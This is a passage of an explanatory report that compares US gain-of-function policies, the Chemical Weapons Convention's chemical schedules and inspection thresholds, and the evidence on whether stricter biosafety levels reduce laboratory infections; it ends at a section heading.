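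Award recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's payment decisions. This wording refers to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A law firm's note on the policy, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (Baer, 2026), describes the new obligations as significant at every stage from review to enforcement.

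### One project under three policies

Suppose a university team wants to study whether a livestock virus could gain the ability to infect another farm species, and plans to do this by making a version that can. The virus does not infect people. It is on the federal select agent list but is not one of the 15 agents in the 2012 policy.

| Policy | Agent | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Not covered | Covered: altered host range | No DURC review |
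| 2024 | Covered: a select agent | Covered: altered host range | Category 1 if reviewers see a serious potential for misuse. Funding is possible with a mitigation plan |
| 2026 | Covered: any harmful agent | Covered, because the team seeks it | No federal funding if an outbreak could seriously damage farming or trade |

The same experiment could go from no dual-use review to a ban. In 2012 it would have been exempt from review only because of which virus it used, although the select agent rules on who may hold that virus would still have applied.

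If the virus were not on the select agent list or in a high risk group, the 2024 answer would change, because Category 1 would not cover it and Category 2 covers only pathogens that threaten people. The 2026 answer would stay the same.

The 2026 result depends on a judgement about consequences. If the team and its university conclude that farmers could easily contain an outbreak, the project falls outside both DGOF and potential DGOF, and needs no independent review. No middle tier applies, because the team is deliberately seeking the outcome. A cautious university might still submit a redesigned version as potential DGOF, but a more confident one could attest that the policy does not apply.

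### Lists compared with outcomes

A list is easy to check and tells scientists whether their work needs extra review before they spend months on a proposal. But lists go out of date. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH policy official, told the Senate that policy seldom moves as fast as science and that oversight needs to be flexible (Wolinetz 2024). The 2012 list still had the same 15 entries when the 2024 policy replaced it. Category 1 of that policy partly addressed this by using the select agent list, which the government must by law review at least every two years. Even frequent reviews may miss a newly engineered agent, which may not have a name yet.

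Researchers can also avoid list-based review by switching to an unlisted relative of a listed agent. Regulators should sometimes want this. Gillum and colleagues cite scientists who recommend less hazardous substitutes for dangerous viruses, though many virologists reply that substitutes often behave too differently to help answer the important questions. The switch is a problem only when the relative is just as dangerous and the people who wrote the list overlooked it.

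An outcome trigger addresses both weaknesses but depends on predictions, which can be wrong or biased. The Congressional Research Service notes that experiments can unintentionally increase virulence or transmissibility. The scientist running the project usually knows the most about the likely result and also has the most to lose from a prediction that triggers review. Reasonable people will also disagree, and a participant in the 2024 workshop worried that two institutions would interpret the same rules very differently.

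Heavy penalties make such disagreements more serious. A university that fears losing five years of funding may report or drop harmless projects, while a less careful one attests that similar work is fine. A vague trigger based on outcomes can therefore lead one institution to over-classify its work and another to under-classify it. Institutions that follow a list at least make the same mistakes.

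The 2024 policy combined the two approaches, using a list for most agents and an outcome test for anything that might cause a human pandemic. That seems sensible, because missing a pandemic pathogen would do the most harm. However, the policy left out unlisted threats to crops and livestock, and the officers in the workshop still found it ambiguous. The 2026 policy could regain some of a list's clarity if agencies published worked examples of projects that do and do not qualify, similar to the practical examples the workshop participants had asked for.

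### What scientists and biosafety officers made of the 2026 text

The US Government's summary describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several "complex and subjective" ones. It is certainly a single standard, and it removes the overlap between earlier policies.

Few of the scientists who commented found the policy clear. ASM (2026) supports strong oversight of pathogen research but calls the definitions broad, the penalty high and the line between DGOF and potential DGOF "ambiguous as written". It also objects that work that followed all existing safety rules might now count as dangerous. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, was more positive about the international provisions, which bar funding for research in countries of concern and require adequate oversight elsewhere. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of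 foreign collaboration*, he called them a step towards bringing other countries up to American standards. Within the US, he would rather the government invest in safer facilities and training than prohibit research.

ASM represents people whose work the policy restricts, so its opposition is not surprising. Lipsitch's criticism is harder to discount, because he wants tighter controls. He had given the 2024 policy an A minus, but he said the new policy's effect could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies implement it, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, argued that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research, as Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported.

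Some biosafety specialists have focused on making the policy text workable. In September, the Pandora Report (2026) noted that David Gillum, who ran the 2024 workshop, and Rebecca Moritz had drafted a white paper on how agencies should implement it and had asked the biosafety community for comments.

Much depends on the agencies' guidance, for which the policy gives two deadlines, 120 days in one place and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline, which passed in mid-November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still told researchers to watch for the guidance. Projects that NIH has already identified as potential DGOF remain paused until the guidance and the review body are in place.

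### Designing an agent on a computer

The policy treats purely computational research much more lightly than laboratory work. Researchers may use federal money to develop biological models and software, and to design new biological agents with them, unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to physically create or modify the agent and the work would meet the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF.

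There is a practical case for drawing the line there. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and many designs would not work. A ban on hazardous modelling would also be hard to define, since a tool that predicts how a virus might escape immunity can help to design a better vaccine against it.

The exemption fits awkwardly with the rest of the 2026 policy, which counts information hazards among the harms. A team could produce and publish a dangerous design without triggering the ban, but another team would lose its funding for proposing to make what it describes. The policy also cannot stop someone outside the federal funding system from using the published design.

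For now, the White House plans to convene a group of agencies to monitor research involving both biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* contrasts this plan with an open letter from the month before, in which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, called for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Screening would apply when someone tries to turn a digital design into physical material, regardless of who funds the work.

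## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention sort chemicals into schedules?

US policymakers moved between two kinds of trigger, lists of dangerous agents and tests of what an experiment might produce. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both a list and a broader test. Its schedules determine what governments must declare and where inspectors may routinely go, and the broader test, called the general purpose criterion, determines what counts as a weapon. Schedules for controlled drugs have a similar name, but they rank substances by potential for abuse and medical value.

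### How dangerous, and how useful?

The treaty's Annex on Chemicals has guidelines for each schedule. They are criteria that "shall be taken into account", so the treaty's members weigh them and do not apply a formula. The main criteria in the OPCW's text are:

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the treaty's aims | High | Significant | Some |
| Toxicity and other properties | Would enable use as a weapon | Could enable it | Might enable it |
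| History as a weapon | Counts towards listing | Not mentioned | Counts towards listing |
| Role as a precursor | Final stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical | Final reactions, or otherwise important, in making a Schedule 1 chemical or a Schedule 2 toxic chemical | Important in making a Schedule 1 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor |
| Legitimate use | Little or none | Not made in large commercial quantities | May be made in large commercial quantities |

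The first four rows concern the chemical's danger as a weapon or an ingredient of one, and the last concerns its value for other purposes. A UK government guide to inspections (2016) describes the schedules as "roughly based on the degree of commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare".

Schedule 1 includes the nerve agent sarin, which has virtually no peaceful use, and two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which PreventionWeb's *Chemical Warfare Agents* describes as an ingredient in pen ink that can also serve as a precursor to mustard agents. Schedule 3 includes hydrogen cyanide and phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and industry still uses today.

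The guidelines give no lethal dose or other number, so two chemists could agree on every measurement of a chemical's toxicity and still disagree about whether it "could" or only "might" enable use as a weapon. Production figures are easier to check, and in practice commercial use probably does more to separate the schedules than these small differences in danger.

### Why phosgene is in Schedule 3

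Phosgene is a choking agent that makes the lungs fill with fluid. It was one of the gases that killed the most people in the First World War. It is the first entry in the OPCW's Schedule 3, and it is in that schedule because manufacturers use it in bulk to make products such as plastics.

A chemical's history as a weapon counts towards listing in both Schedule 1 and Schedule 3, so phosgene's history alone could have put it in either. It is in Schedule 3 because it also has commercial uses. Schedule 1 rules would have limited each country to one tonne of phosgene and ruled out its use in ordinary manufacturing, so the plastics industry would have had to find a substitute or close some of its plants.

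Biosafety levels work differently, since a laboratory cannot use weaker containment just because its pathogen is commercially valuable. One reason to accept this difference is that strict controls burden more people when a chemical has many legitimate users, so putting a widely used chemical in the top tier needs a stronger justification.

The other reason is that a stock of a chemical with legitimate uses is weaker evidence of a weapons programme. An inspector who finds several tonnes of phosgene at a plastics factory learns very little, because some plastics are made with it, whereas a government would struggle to explain several tonnes of sarin innocently.

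People can mistake a schedule number for a ranking of hazard. India's national authority for the Convention, the NACWC, summarises Schedules 1, 2 and 3 as chemical weapons, precursors to chemical weapons and dual-use chemicals, respectively. This summary is useful to a company checking its duties, but it is inaccurate. Schedules 2 and 3 each contain both toxic chemicals and precursors, and phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, is a chemical weapon whenever someone holds it for use as one.

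### Schedule 1: one tonne for a whole country

The detailed controls are in the treaty's Verification Annex. Its part on Schedule 1, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, permits these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, which include work on defences against chemical weapons.

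No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for these purposes at any time. The limit applies to all of them combined. Nor may a country acquire more than a tonne in a year, so it cannot use up its stock and keep replacing it. Within those limits, the annex allows production at four kinds of site:

- Each country may have a single small-scale facility, which can produce for any of the permitted purposes.
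- One other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes.
- Further facilities may each make up to 10 kg a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, with the government's approval.
- Laboratories may each make less than 100 g a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. The treaty does not require declarations or inspections for them, though national law can be stricter.

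The annex also restricts the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the production lines must not be set up for continuous operation. A government that wanted to produce an arsenal there would have to rebuild the site as well as falsify its records.

The first three kinds of site face the treaty's heaviest reporting duties. A government must declare a new facility at least 180 days before it opens. Every year it reports what the facility made. It also reports what the facility is expected to make the following year, at least 90 days before that year begins. OPCW inspectors visit and can monitor the site with instruments. The annex sets no maximum number of visits and bases their frequency on risk.

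A member state may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member state, which may not pass them on to a third state. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer. For transfers of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use, notice by the time of transfer is enough, because a 30-day wait would hold up useful work over a tiny quantity.

### Schedules 2 and 3: the amount matters

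For the other schedules, the controls depend on both the chemical and its quantity. Each schedule has a lower threshold, above which the government must declare the site to the OPCW, and a higher one, above which inspectors may visit routinely.

Schedule 2 thresholds depend on the type of chemical. According to the annex's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a government must declare a site if any plant there handles more than 100 kg of a toxic chemical or one tonne of a precursor in a year. The threshold is only 1 kg for toxic chemicals starred in the schedule. The inspection thresholds are ten times as high.

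The annex's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* sets the same thresholds for toxic chemicals and precursors, at 30 tonnes for declaration and 200 tonnes for inspection. By comparison, a plant can come under routine inspection for just over 10 kg of a starred Schedule 2 chemical, about one 20,000th of the Schedule 3 amount.

The schedules also differ in which activities count towards the thresholds for declaring a site. For Schedule 2, production, processing and consumption all count. The Convention defines processing as physical work, such as mixing or purifying, and consumption as turning the chemical into another one. For Schedule 3, only production counts, so buying phosgene and using it to make something else does not by itself require a company to declare its site.

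Schedule 2 sites also stay under scrutiny for longer. A plant is still covered if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years, whereas under Schedule 3, only the previous year matters.

Smaller amounts may still count toward the national totals that each government sends to the OPCW. The UK government collects figures from firms for these totals and tells them that reporting does not automatically make them subject to inspection. The totals include imports and exports, so the OPCW can compare what one country reports sending with what another reports receiving.

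Trade with countries outside the treaty follows the same gradation. Companies may not send these countries Schedule 2 chemicals, but they may send Schedule 3 chemicals if the recipient government certifies what the chemicals are for and promises not to transfer them again.

### Plants that make unlisted chemicals

A modern chemical plant can often switch products, so a factory that makes only unlisted chemicals this year might be able to make a listed one next year. The UK government's inspection guide gives this as the reason for including such plants.

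The rules apply to "discrete organic chemicals", which are broadly carbon compounds that chemists can identify individually. The annex's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* requires governments to list any site that synthesises more than 200 tonnes of them a year in total. The threshold falls to 30 tonnes at a single plant for any one of these chemicals that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in many known chemical weapons. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

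These plants form a fourth tier beneath the three schedules. The tiers below Schedule 1 compare as follows:

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Unscheduled organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration above | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine |
| Routine inspection above | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes in total, or 200 tonnes of one containing those elements |
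| Choice of site | Based on risk | Weighted random selection | Weighted random selection |
| Minimum notice | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Normal maximum length | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Sampling | Required | Optional | Optional |

At Schedule 2 sites, inspectors check whether anyone has diverted the declared chemical to a prohibited use, and the site must give them access to the relevant records. In the two tiers below, they see records only if the inspected government agrees that it would help. Inspectors in all three tiers also look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, so much of the purpose of the lower tiers is to stop ordinary factories from secretly making chemical weapons.

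No site in these tiers can receive more than two routine inspections a year under the rules for its tier. Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants in each country also share an annual cap of three inspections plus 5% of the declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. This formula gives a large chemical industry thinner coverage than a small one. A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight inspections a year (3 + 5). The cap reaches its maximum at 340 sites, so a country with 1,000 can still receive no more than 20, or one for every 50 sites.

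### One factory under the thresholds

The table shows what a government must do as a commercial plant's output of a single chemical grows, depending on the chemical's tier. "Inspection" means that the government must declare the site and the OPCW may also inspect it routinely.

| Output per year | Schedule 2 toxic chemical, without a star | Schedule 2 precursor | Schedule 3 chemical | Unscheduled, with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Other unscheduled organic chemical |
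|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kg | Declaration | None | None | None | None |
| 5 tonnes | Inspection | Declaration | None | None | None |
| 50 tonnes | Inspection | Inspection | Declaration | Declaration | None |
| 500 tonnes | Inspection | Inspection | Inspection | Inspection | Inspection |

The table has no column for Schedule 1 because an ordinary commercial plant may not make even 500 kg of a Schedule 1 chemical. That is half of a country's total allowance, and a country may make that much only at its single small-scale facility.

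Suppose an ink manufacturer mixes 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year into its products. Thiodiglycol is a Schedule 2 precursor and mixing counts as processing, so the government must declare the site. Mixtures with a low concentration of the chemical are generally exempt, but the manufacturer starts with the concentrated ingredient. If its use grows to 12 tonnes a year, inspectors may also visit.

The company then builds a second plant on the site to make phosgene. If the plant makes 50 tonnes a year, the government has to declare it too. If it makes 500 tonnes, the site also enters the pool from which the OPCW randomly selects sites for Schedule 3 inspections. If the company buys its phosgene instead, the phosgene adds nothing to the site's declaration.

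Finally, the company opens a medical research laboratory that works with a Schedule 1 toxin. If the laboratory makes 50 g a year, the treaty requires no declaration. To make 1 kg, the laboratory needs government approval, and the government must give the OPCW 180 days' notice and accept systematic inspection. These controls are stricter than those for 500 tonnes of phosgene. For 20 kg, the researchers must get the toxin from the country's single small-scale facility or from another member state.

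### Why an unlisted chemical can still be a weapon

The legal definition of a chemical weapon covers every toxic chemical and precursor, except those intended for permitted purposes in types and quantities that fit those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes.

There are four groups of permitted purposes:

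- peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including riot control

Prohibition is therefore the default, even for chemicals nobody has invented yet, as Jean Pascal Zanders, a specialist in chemical disarmament, points out in *What is a chemical weapon? When is chlorine a chemical weapon?* (2018).

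Thiodiglycol is lawful if its owner intends to make ink with it, but it is a chemical weapon if the owner intends to make mustard agent. The user's circumstances matter too. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but the OPCW explains that it becomes a chemical weapon when an army uses it as a method of warfare.

The condition on quantities makes it harder to disguise a weapons stockpile by stating a permitted purpose. Suppose a government says it keeps a toxic chemical to test gas masks, and the tests need a few kilograms a year. A store of several hundred tonnes would not fit that purpose, and repeating the claim would not make it lawful.

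The drafters could therefore leave the schedules incomplete without making unlisted weapons legal. Listing still matters because it brings a full set of controls. The schedules stayed unchanged until 2019, when members agreed to add three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). These additions included the Novichok nerve agents. The OPCW (2020) confirmed to governments that the existing Schedule 1 declaration rules applied to the additions once the change took effect, so members did not need to write new ones.

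### Chlorine

Chlorine was a weapon in the First World War and, like phosgene, it attacks the lungs, but it is not on any schedule. The rules for unscheduled organic chemicals do not cover it either, because it contains no carbon.

Chlorine seems to meet the guidelines for Schedule 3, since it has been used as a weapon and industry makes it in large quantities. Zanders gives two reasons why it is not listed. None of the diplomats who negotiated the treaty in the late 1980s and early 1990s believed that anyone would choose chlorine as a weapon again. The volume produced, traded and consumed worldwide, more than 55 million tonnes a year, was also too great for any workable inspection system.

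The negotiators were wrong about the first point. In April 2020, OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the village of Lataminah in March 2017 (Space War, *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks*, 2020). Although sarin is in the strictest schedule and chlorine is in none, both counted as chemical weapons in these attacks under the general purpose criterion.

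Zanders wrote in 2018 that Russia tended to emphasise the schedules rather than the criterion, and that this influenced its position on chlorine. The treaty's text does not support treating the schedules as a complete list of weapons, but a government that wants to excuse a chlorine attack can still present them that way.

The argument about volume has held up better. If members added chlorine to Schedule 3, governments would have to declare every site that made more than 30 tonnes. But they would report each site's output only in broad ranges, such as 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes, which are too coarse to reveal a small diversion. The cap on inspections would also stay the same, so inspecting chlorine plants would leave fewer visits for plants where inspectors might learn more.

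Instead, governments have to control access to chlorine themselves. The treaty requires each government to adopt the "necessary measures" to keep toxic chemicals, scheduled or not, out of prohibited use. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* suggests reporting requirements, codes of practice and export controls, and names chlorine as an unscheduled chemical of concern. Governments must also make it a crime for people and companies to do what the treaty forbids states to do. These measures can target theft and suspicious purchases, which an annual production figure would not show, but their quality depends on each government.

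### What inspectors can find

A law based on purpose is harder to enforce than a list, because inspectors can measure a quantity but have to infer an intention. Routine inspections provide limited help in judging intent. The OPCW describes them as cooperative events at which inspectors check declarations and "do not adopt an investigative approach".

A government can also hide scheduled chemicals by lying in its declarations. In May 2026 an OPCW team in Syria found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Stricter thresholds for chemical factories would not have exposed weapons the government had not declared.

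A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can request a challenge inspection anywhere on that member's territory, and the other government may not refuse. That government learns the location as little as 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive in the country. A challenge inspection does not depend on a schedule, a tonnage or an earlier declaration, so a member could request one at a chlorine works as well as at a suspected sarin plant.

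## What evidence shows that the stricter tiers reduce risk?

The best evidence would be a comparison of infections per hour worked among people doing the same task with the same pathogen, some at BSL-2 and others at BSL-3. No such study seems to exist, partly because a laboratory cannot ethically handle a BSL-3 agent under weaker controls just to see who falls ill. The available evidence comes from equipment tests, accident reports and models, and it is stronger for individual controls than for whole tiers.

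### Measurement, judgement and negotiation

Engineers can measure how many particles a filter removes, and technicians can test the airflow in a biosafety cabinet. But experts relied largely on experience to decide which practices, equipment and building features belong together at each biosafety level.

US dual-use policy depends even more on judgement. A committee of scientists chose the original experiments of concern, and officials later chose the controls. The policies describe the boundaries in phrases such as "substantial risk", so nobody could have calculated those boundaries from accident data.

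Governments negotiated the thresholds in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The declaration threshold for every Schedule 3 chemical is 30 tonnes, whether it is a lethal gas such as phosgene or a much less toxic precursor, while thresholds calculated from toxicity would differ between chemicals. The negotiators probably wanted round figures that companies could follow and inspectors could manage, which would fit Zanders's account of why they left out chlorine.

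### The 2008 review of biosafety measures

The best-known review of whether biosafety controls work is *Evidence-based biosafety* (Kimman, Smit and Klein, 2008). It examined published evidence on measures that protect people and the environment from pathogens and genetically modified microorganisms. The review looked for evidence at three levels: individual procedures and pieces of equipment, whole laboratories, and infections among people.

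The reviewers found that data on how well equipment and laboratories contain microbes were scarce and fragmented, so they treated laboratory-acquired infections as an important test of the whole system. Most of those infections had no identified direct cause. The reviewers suggested that either nobody had noticed a failure or the containment had been insufficient.

A laboratory infection could mean that a control failed or that the tier itself is too weak. If the cause of the infection is unknown, a regulator cannot tell which.

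The review also found far fewer reported accidents with genetically modified microorganisms than with unmodified ones. The two groups may also differ in how much work is done with them and how hazardous they are, so this does not show that the rules for modified organisms work better.

Finally, the reviewers could not say how much any one measure contributes to overall safety. A regulator who wanted to drop one BSL-3 requirement to save money would not know how much protection the laboratory would lose.

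Many of these gaps remained 15 years later. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, looked for evidence behind common practices for handling nine pathogens or groups of pathogens. They found little evidence on how often laboratories should recertify biosafety cabinets, although once a year is the norm. It was also unclear whether showering when leaving some laboratories removes pathogens or mainly reminds staff to change their clothes. They warned against biosafety "folklore", meaning procedures that staff follow because they always have.

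Adding an untested control to a tier may even make it less safe. The same researchers point out that unnecessary measures can distract or demotivate staff, and that unsound ones can give them a false sense of security.

A filter that removes 99.99% of particles greatly reduces exposure from the air that passes through it. The missing evidence is about how often people make mistakes that bypass the filter, and how much the tier's other controls help when they do.

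### What the infection counts show

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) draws on reports from journals, online databases and the media. It lists 309 people infected with a total of 51 pathogens, and eight of them died. It also lists 16 accidental escapes of pathogens from containment.

| Risk group of the pathogen | Infections | Escapes |
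|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251 (81%) | 3 (19%) |
| 2 or 3, depending on the country | 12 (4%) | 0 |
| 3 | 39 (13%) | 12 (75%) |
| 4 | 3 (1%) | 1 (6%) |
| Not assigned | 4 (1%) | 0 |

The table does not reliably show whether strict controls work. Many more people handle Group 2 pathogens, which could explain why so few infections involved the most dangerous ones. The escape column could make strict controls look less effective than they are, because a serious escape is more likely to be reported than a minor one. The table also sorts pathogens by risk group, which does not always match the biosafety level of the laboratory.

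The bacterium *Salmonella* Typhimurium caused 154 of the infections, including 109 in a single US outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories. Without those 154 infections, Group 2's share falls from 81% to about 63%.

Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69% of infections to procedural errors and only 9% to unknown causes. This seems to contradict the 2008 review, but their definition of a procedural error includes suspected breaches, and 150 of the *Salmonella* Typhimurium cases fall into that category. Procedural errors account for about 41% of the other infections.

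A newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 infections in 250 reports from 2000 to 2024 and concluded that most causes are unknown or under-reported. The total is more than double the earlier review's, which three more years of accidents are unlikely to explain. Much of the increase probably comes from differences in how the two teams searched and what they included, which makes these counts a poor measure of laboratory safety.

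### The missing denominators

To compare biosafety levels, researchers would need to know how many people work at each level, for how long, and how many of them become infected. Even the number of laboratories is uncertain. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories in the United States in 2008 but no official figure for the world.

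The infection counts are incomplete as well. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. The Congressional Research Service found that US reporting duties depend on the agent and the source of funding, and that no single repository collects the reports. It cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens is in the private sector.

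The US select agent programme comes closer to providing a rate. From 2004 to 2010, CDC received 639 reports of releases, 11 of which involved laboratory-acquired infections. In 2010, 10,639 people had approved access to these agents. If that number had been the same in all seven years, the rate would have been about 1.5 infections per 10,000 people a year.

By comparison, *Laboratory Areas*, a guide from the International Society for Infectious Diseases, gives roughly 1 to 5 infections per 1,000 laboratory employees. If that is also an annual rate, people with access to select agents had between 7 and 34 times fewer infections, which is consistent with strict rules reducing risk. But some people with approved access may rarely handle the agents, and the programme covers pathogens that need different biosafety levels, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to biosafety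 level.

Better reporting would not solve the problem quickly, because infections are rare. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes only nine incidents that led to infections, too few for a useful comparison between biosafety levels. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience with pathogens, so inexperience does not explain the cases.

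Dhawan (2025), in *Modeling risk of inadvertent laboratory origin outbreaks*, used a statistical model of incidents from 2000 to 2024 to predict which would lead to deaths or large outbreaks. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.88 for deaths and 0.77 for large outbreaks, though with low precision and wide margins of error. The model covers only incidents that happened, so it cannot show whether a stricter level would have prevented them.

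### Accidents in the right tier

Some of the best-known laboratory accidents involved pathogens that the rules already placed in a strict tier.

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox, and she died the following month. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, which Britain placed in its strictest category. The official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably reached her through the air ducts. Expert witnesses disputed that route at the university's trial for safety offences, and the court acquitted the university. The virus almost certainly came from the laboratory, but investigators never established how Parker caught it.

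After the 2003 SARS epidemic ended, the virus infected laboratory workers in three places. Blacksell and colleagues attribute all three incidents to procedural errors. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* gives the biosafety level of each laboratory.

| Place and date | Level | People exposed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, August 2003 | BSL-3 | 84 | 1 |
| Taiwan, December 2003 | BSL-4 | 74 | 1 |
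| Beijing, April 2004 | BSL-3 | 747 | 11 |

The Singapore patient was a student working on West Nile virus samples that turned out to be contaminated with the SARS virus. The Taiwan infection happened in a laboratory at the highest biosafety level. In Beijing, the virus spread outside the laboratory. Assigning SARS to a higher tier would not have helped much in any of these cases, because staff had not followed the procedures of the tier they were already in.

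The anthrax incident at CDC in June 2014 involved a different weakness, the transfer of samples between tiers. Staff in a high-containment laboratory sent samples to lower-level laboratories believing they had killed the bacteria, but some may have survived. Dozens of people were potentially exposed, though none fell ill. The lower-level laboratories had suitable controls for dead bacteria, and stricter rules at either level might not have caught the mistake.

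Buildings fail too. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease virus escaped through old, damaged drains at the Pirbright site in England and reached nearby farms.

These cases show that a strict tier can fail, but not how often. They also leave out the controls' successes, since an infection that a respirator or an airlock prevents usually leaves no record.

### An attempt to put numbers on the risk

When the White House paused some gain-of-function research in 2014, NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, described how the team modelled accidents:

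1. It estimated the chance of an infection outside containment, using fault trees. These diagrams break an accident down into the human errors and equipment failures that would have to occur.
2. It estimated the chance that the infection would start an outbreak and escape local control.
3. It estimated the illness and death that a global outbreak would cause.

The risk is the product of the three. The team interviewed researchers and safety staff where the scientific literature had gaps. It then ran the accident model many times with different plausible inputs (Monte Carlo simulation) to see how much the results varied.

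In Casagrande's model, the chance of a laboratory infection with pandemic influenza at BSL-3 was about a tenth (range 7% to 15%) of the chance with seasonal influenza at BSL-2. Casagrande also concluded that moving modified seasonal strains to BSL-3 might offset their extra risk, mostly because staff would have more respiratory protection.

The tenfold difference is the closest evidence to a measured benefit of a stricter tier, but it came from a model, not from counting infections at the two levels. Factors other than the biosafety level also affected the figures, since the one for SARS, also at BSL-3, was 3% of the one for seasonal influenza.

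Human error was the largest part of the risk and the part with the least data. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. But the team found only one set of error rates from biological laboratories, which covered animal bites. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that the team borrowed the other rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

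NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but because of the missing data, Gryphon could properly estimate only relative risk, meaning how much more or less dangerous one kind of work is than another. An advantage of comparing risks this way is that if an error rate is wrong by the same factor on both sides, that factor cancels out.

### Objections to the numbers

*A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) criticised the draft report's attempt to illustrate absolute risk. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years. It assumed that three had happened unnoticed in those 2,000 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.0015 infections per laboratory per year. In the model, about 2% of infections caused a local outbreak, and about 20% of those outbreaks became pandemics.

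- One laboratory: 0.0015 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.000006 pandemics a year.
- All 100 laboratories: 0.0006 pandemics a year, or one every 1,700 years or so.

Gryphon gave a range of 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz called the assumed three infections a guess and thought the true number was probably higher. A worker who catches seasonal influenza in the laboratory may have no symptoms, or may assume it came from someone at home.

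The guess has some statistical basis. When nobody has observed an event in a given number of trials, statisticians often use three divided by that number as an upper limit on its rate, with 95% confidence. For 2,000 laboratory-years without an observed infection, that limit is three infections per 2,000 laboratory-years. But the rule only works if someone would have noticed an infection, which Klotz disputes.

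He also objected to expressing the risk as years between pandemics, because a long interval can make dangerous work sound safe. In his example, based mostly on Gryphon's figures, a laboratory studying bird flu adapted to spread between mammals would start a pandemic about once every 5.6 million years. If that pandemic killed 90 million people, the expected toll from that one laboratory would still be about 16 deaths a year.

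That figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Klotz assumed that the virus would kill 5% of those infected. If it killed 0.1%, the toll would fall to about one death every three years. He also argued that one infected researcher could start a pandemic far more easily than Gryphon's model implied, which would raise his figure 50-fold to 820 deaths a year. Changing just these two assumptions produces estimates that differ by a factor of 2,500.

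Klotz also complained that the draft often gave no sources for its figures and left out CDC's records of accidents with select agents. He had less than a month to read a report of about 1,000 pages, and he favoured banning live work with these bird flu strains. Even so, his central objection is sound, since Gryphon itself described its estimate of the infection rate as weak.

Casagrande (2016) also argued at a meeting that February that knowing how much riskier a modified strain is than the original can justify extra precautions, but doesn't show whether the experiment should go ahead, because nobody had agreed how much risk was acceptable. His example was a modified seasonal influenza strain that was two to three times more likely to escape local control and might kill ten times as many people, making it 20 to 30 times riskier than the original.

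### Evidence on deliberate misuse

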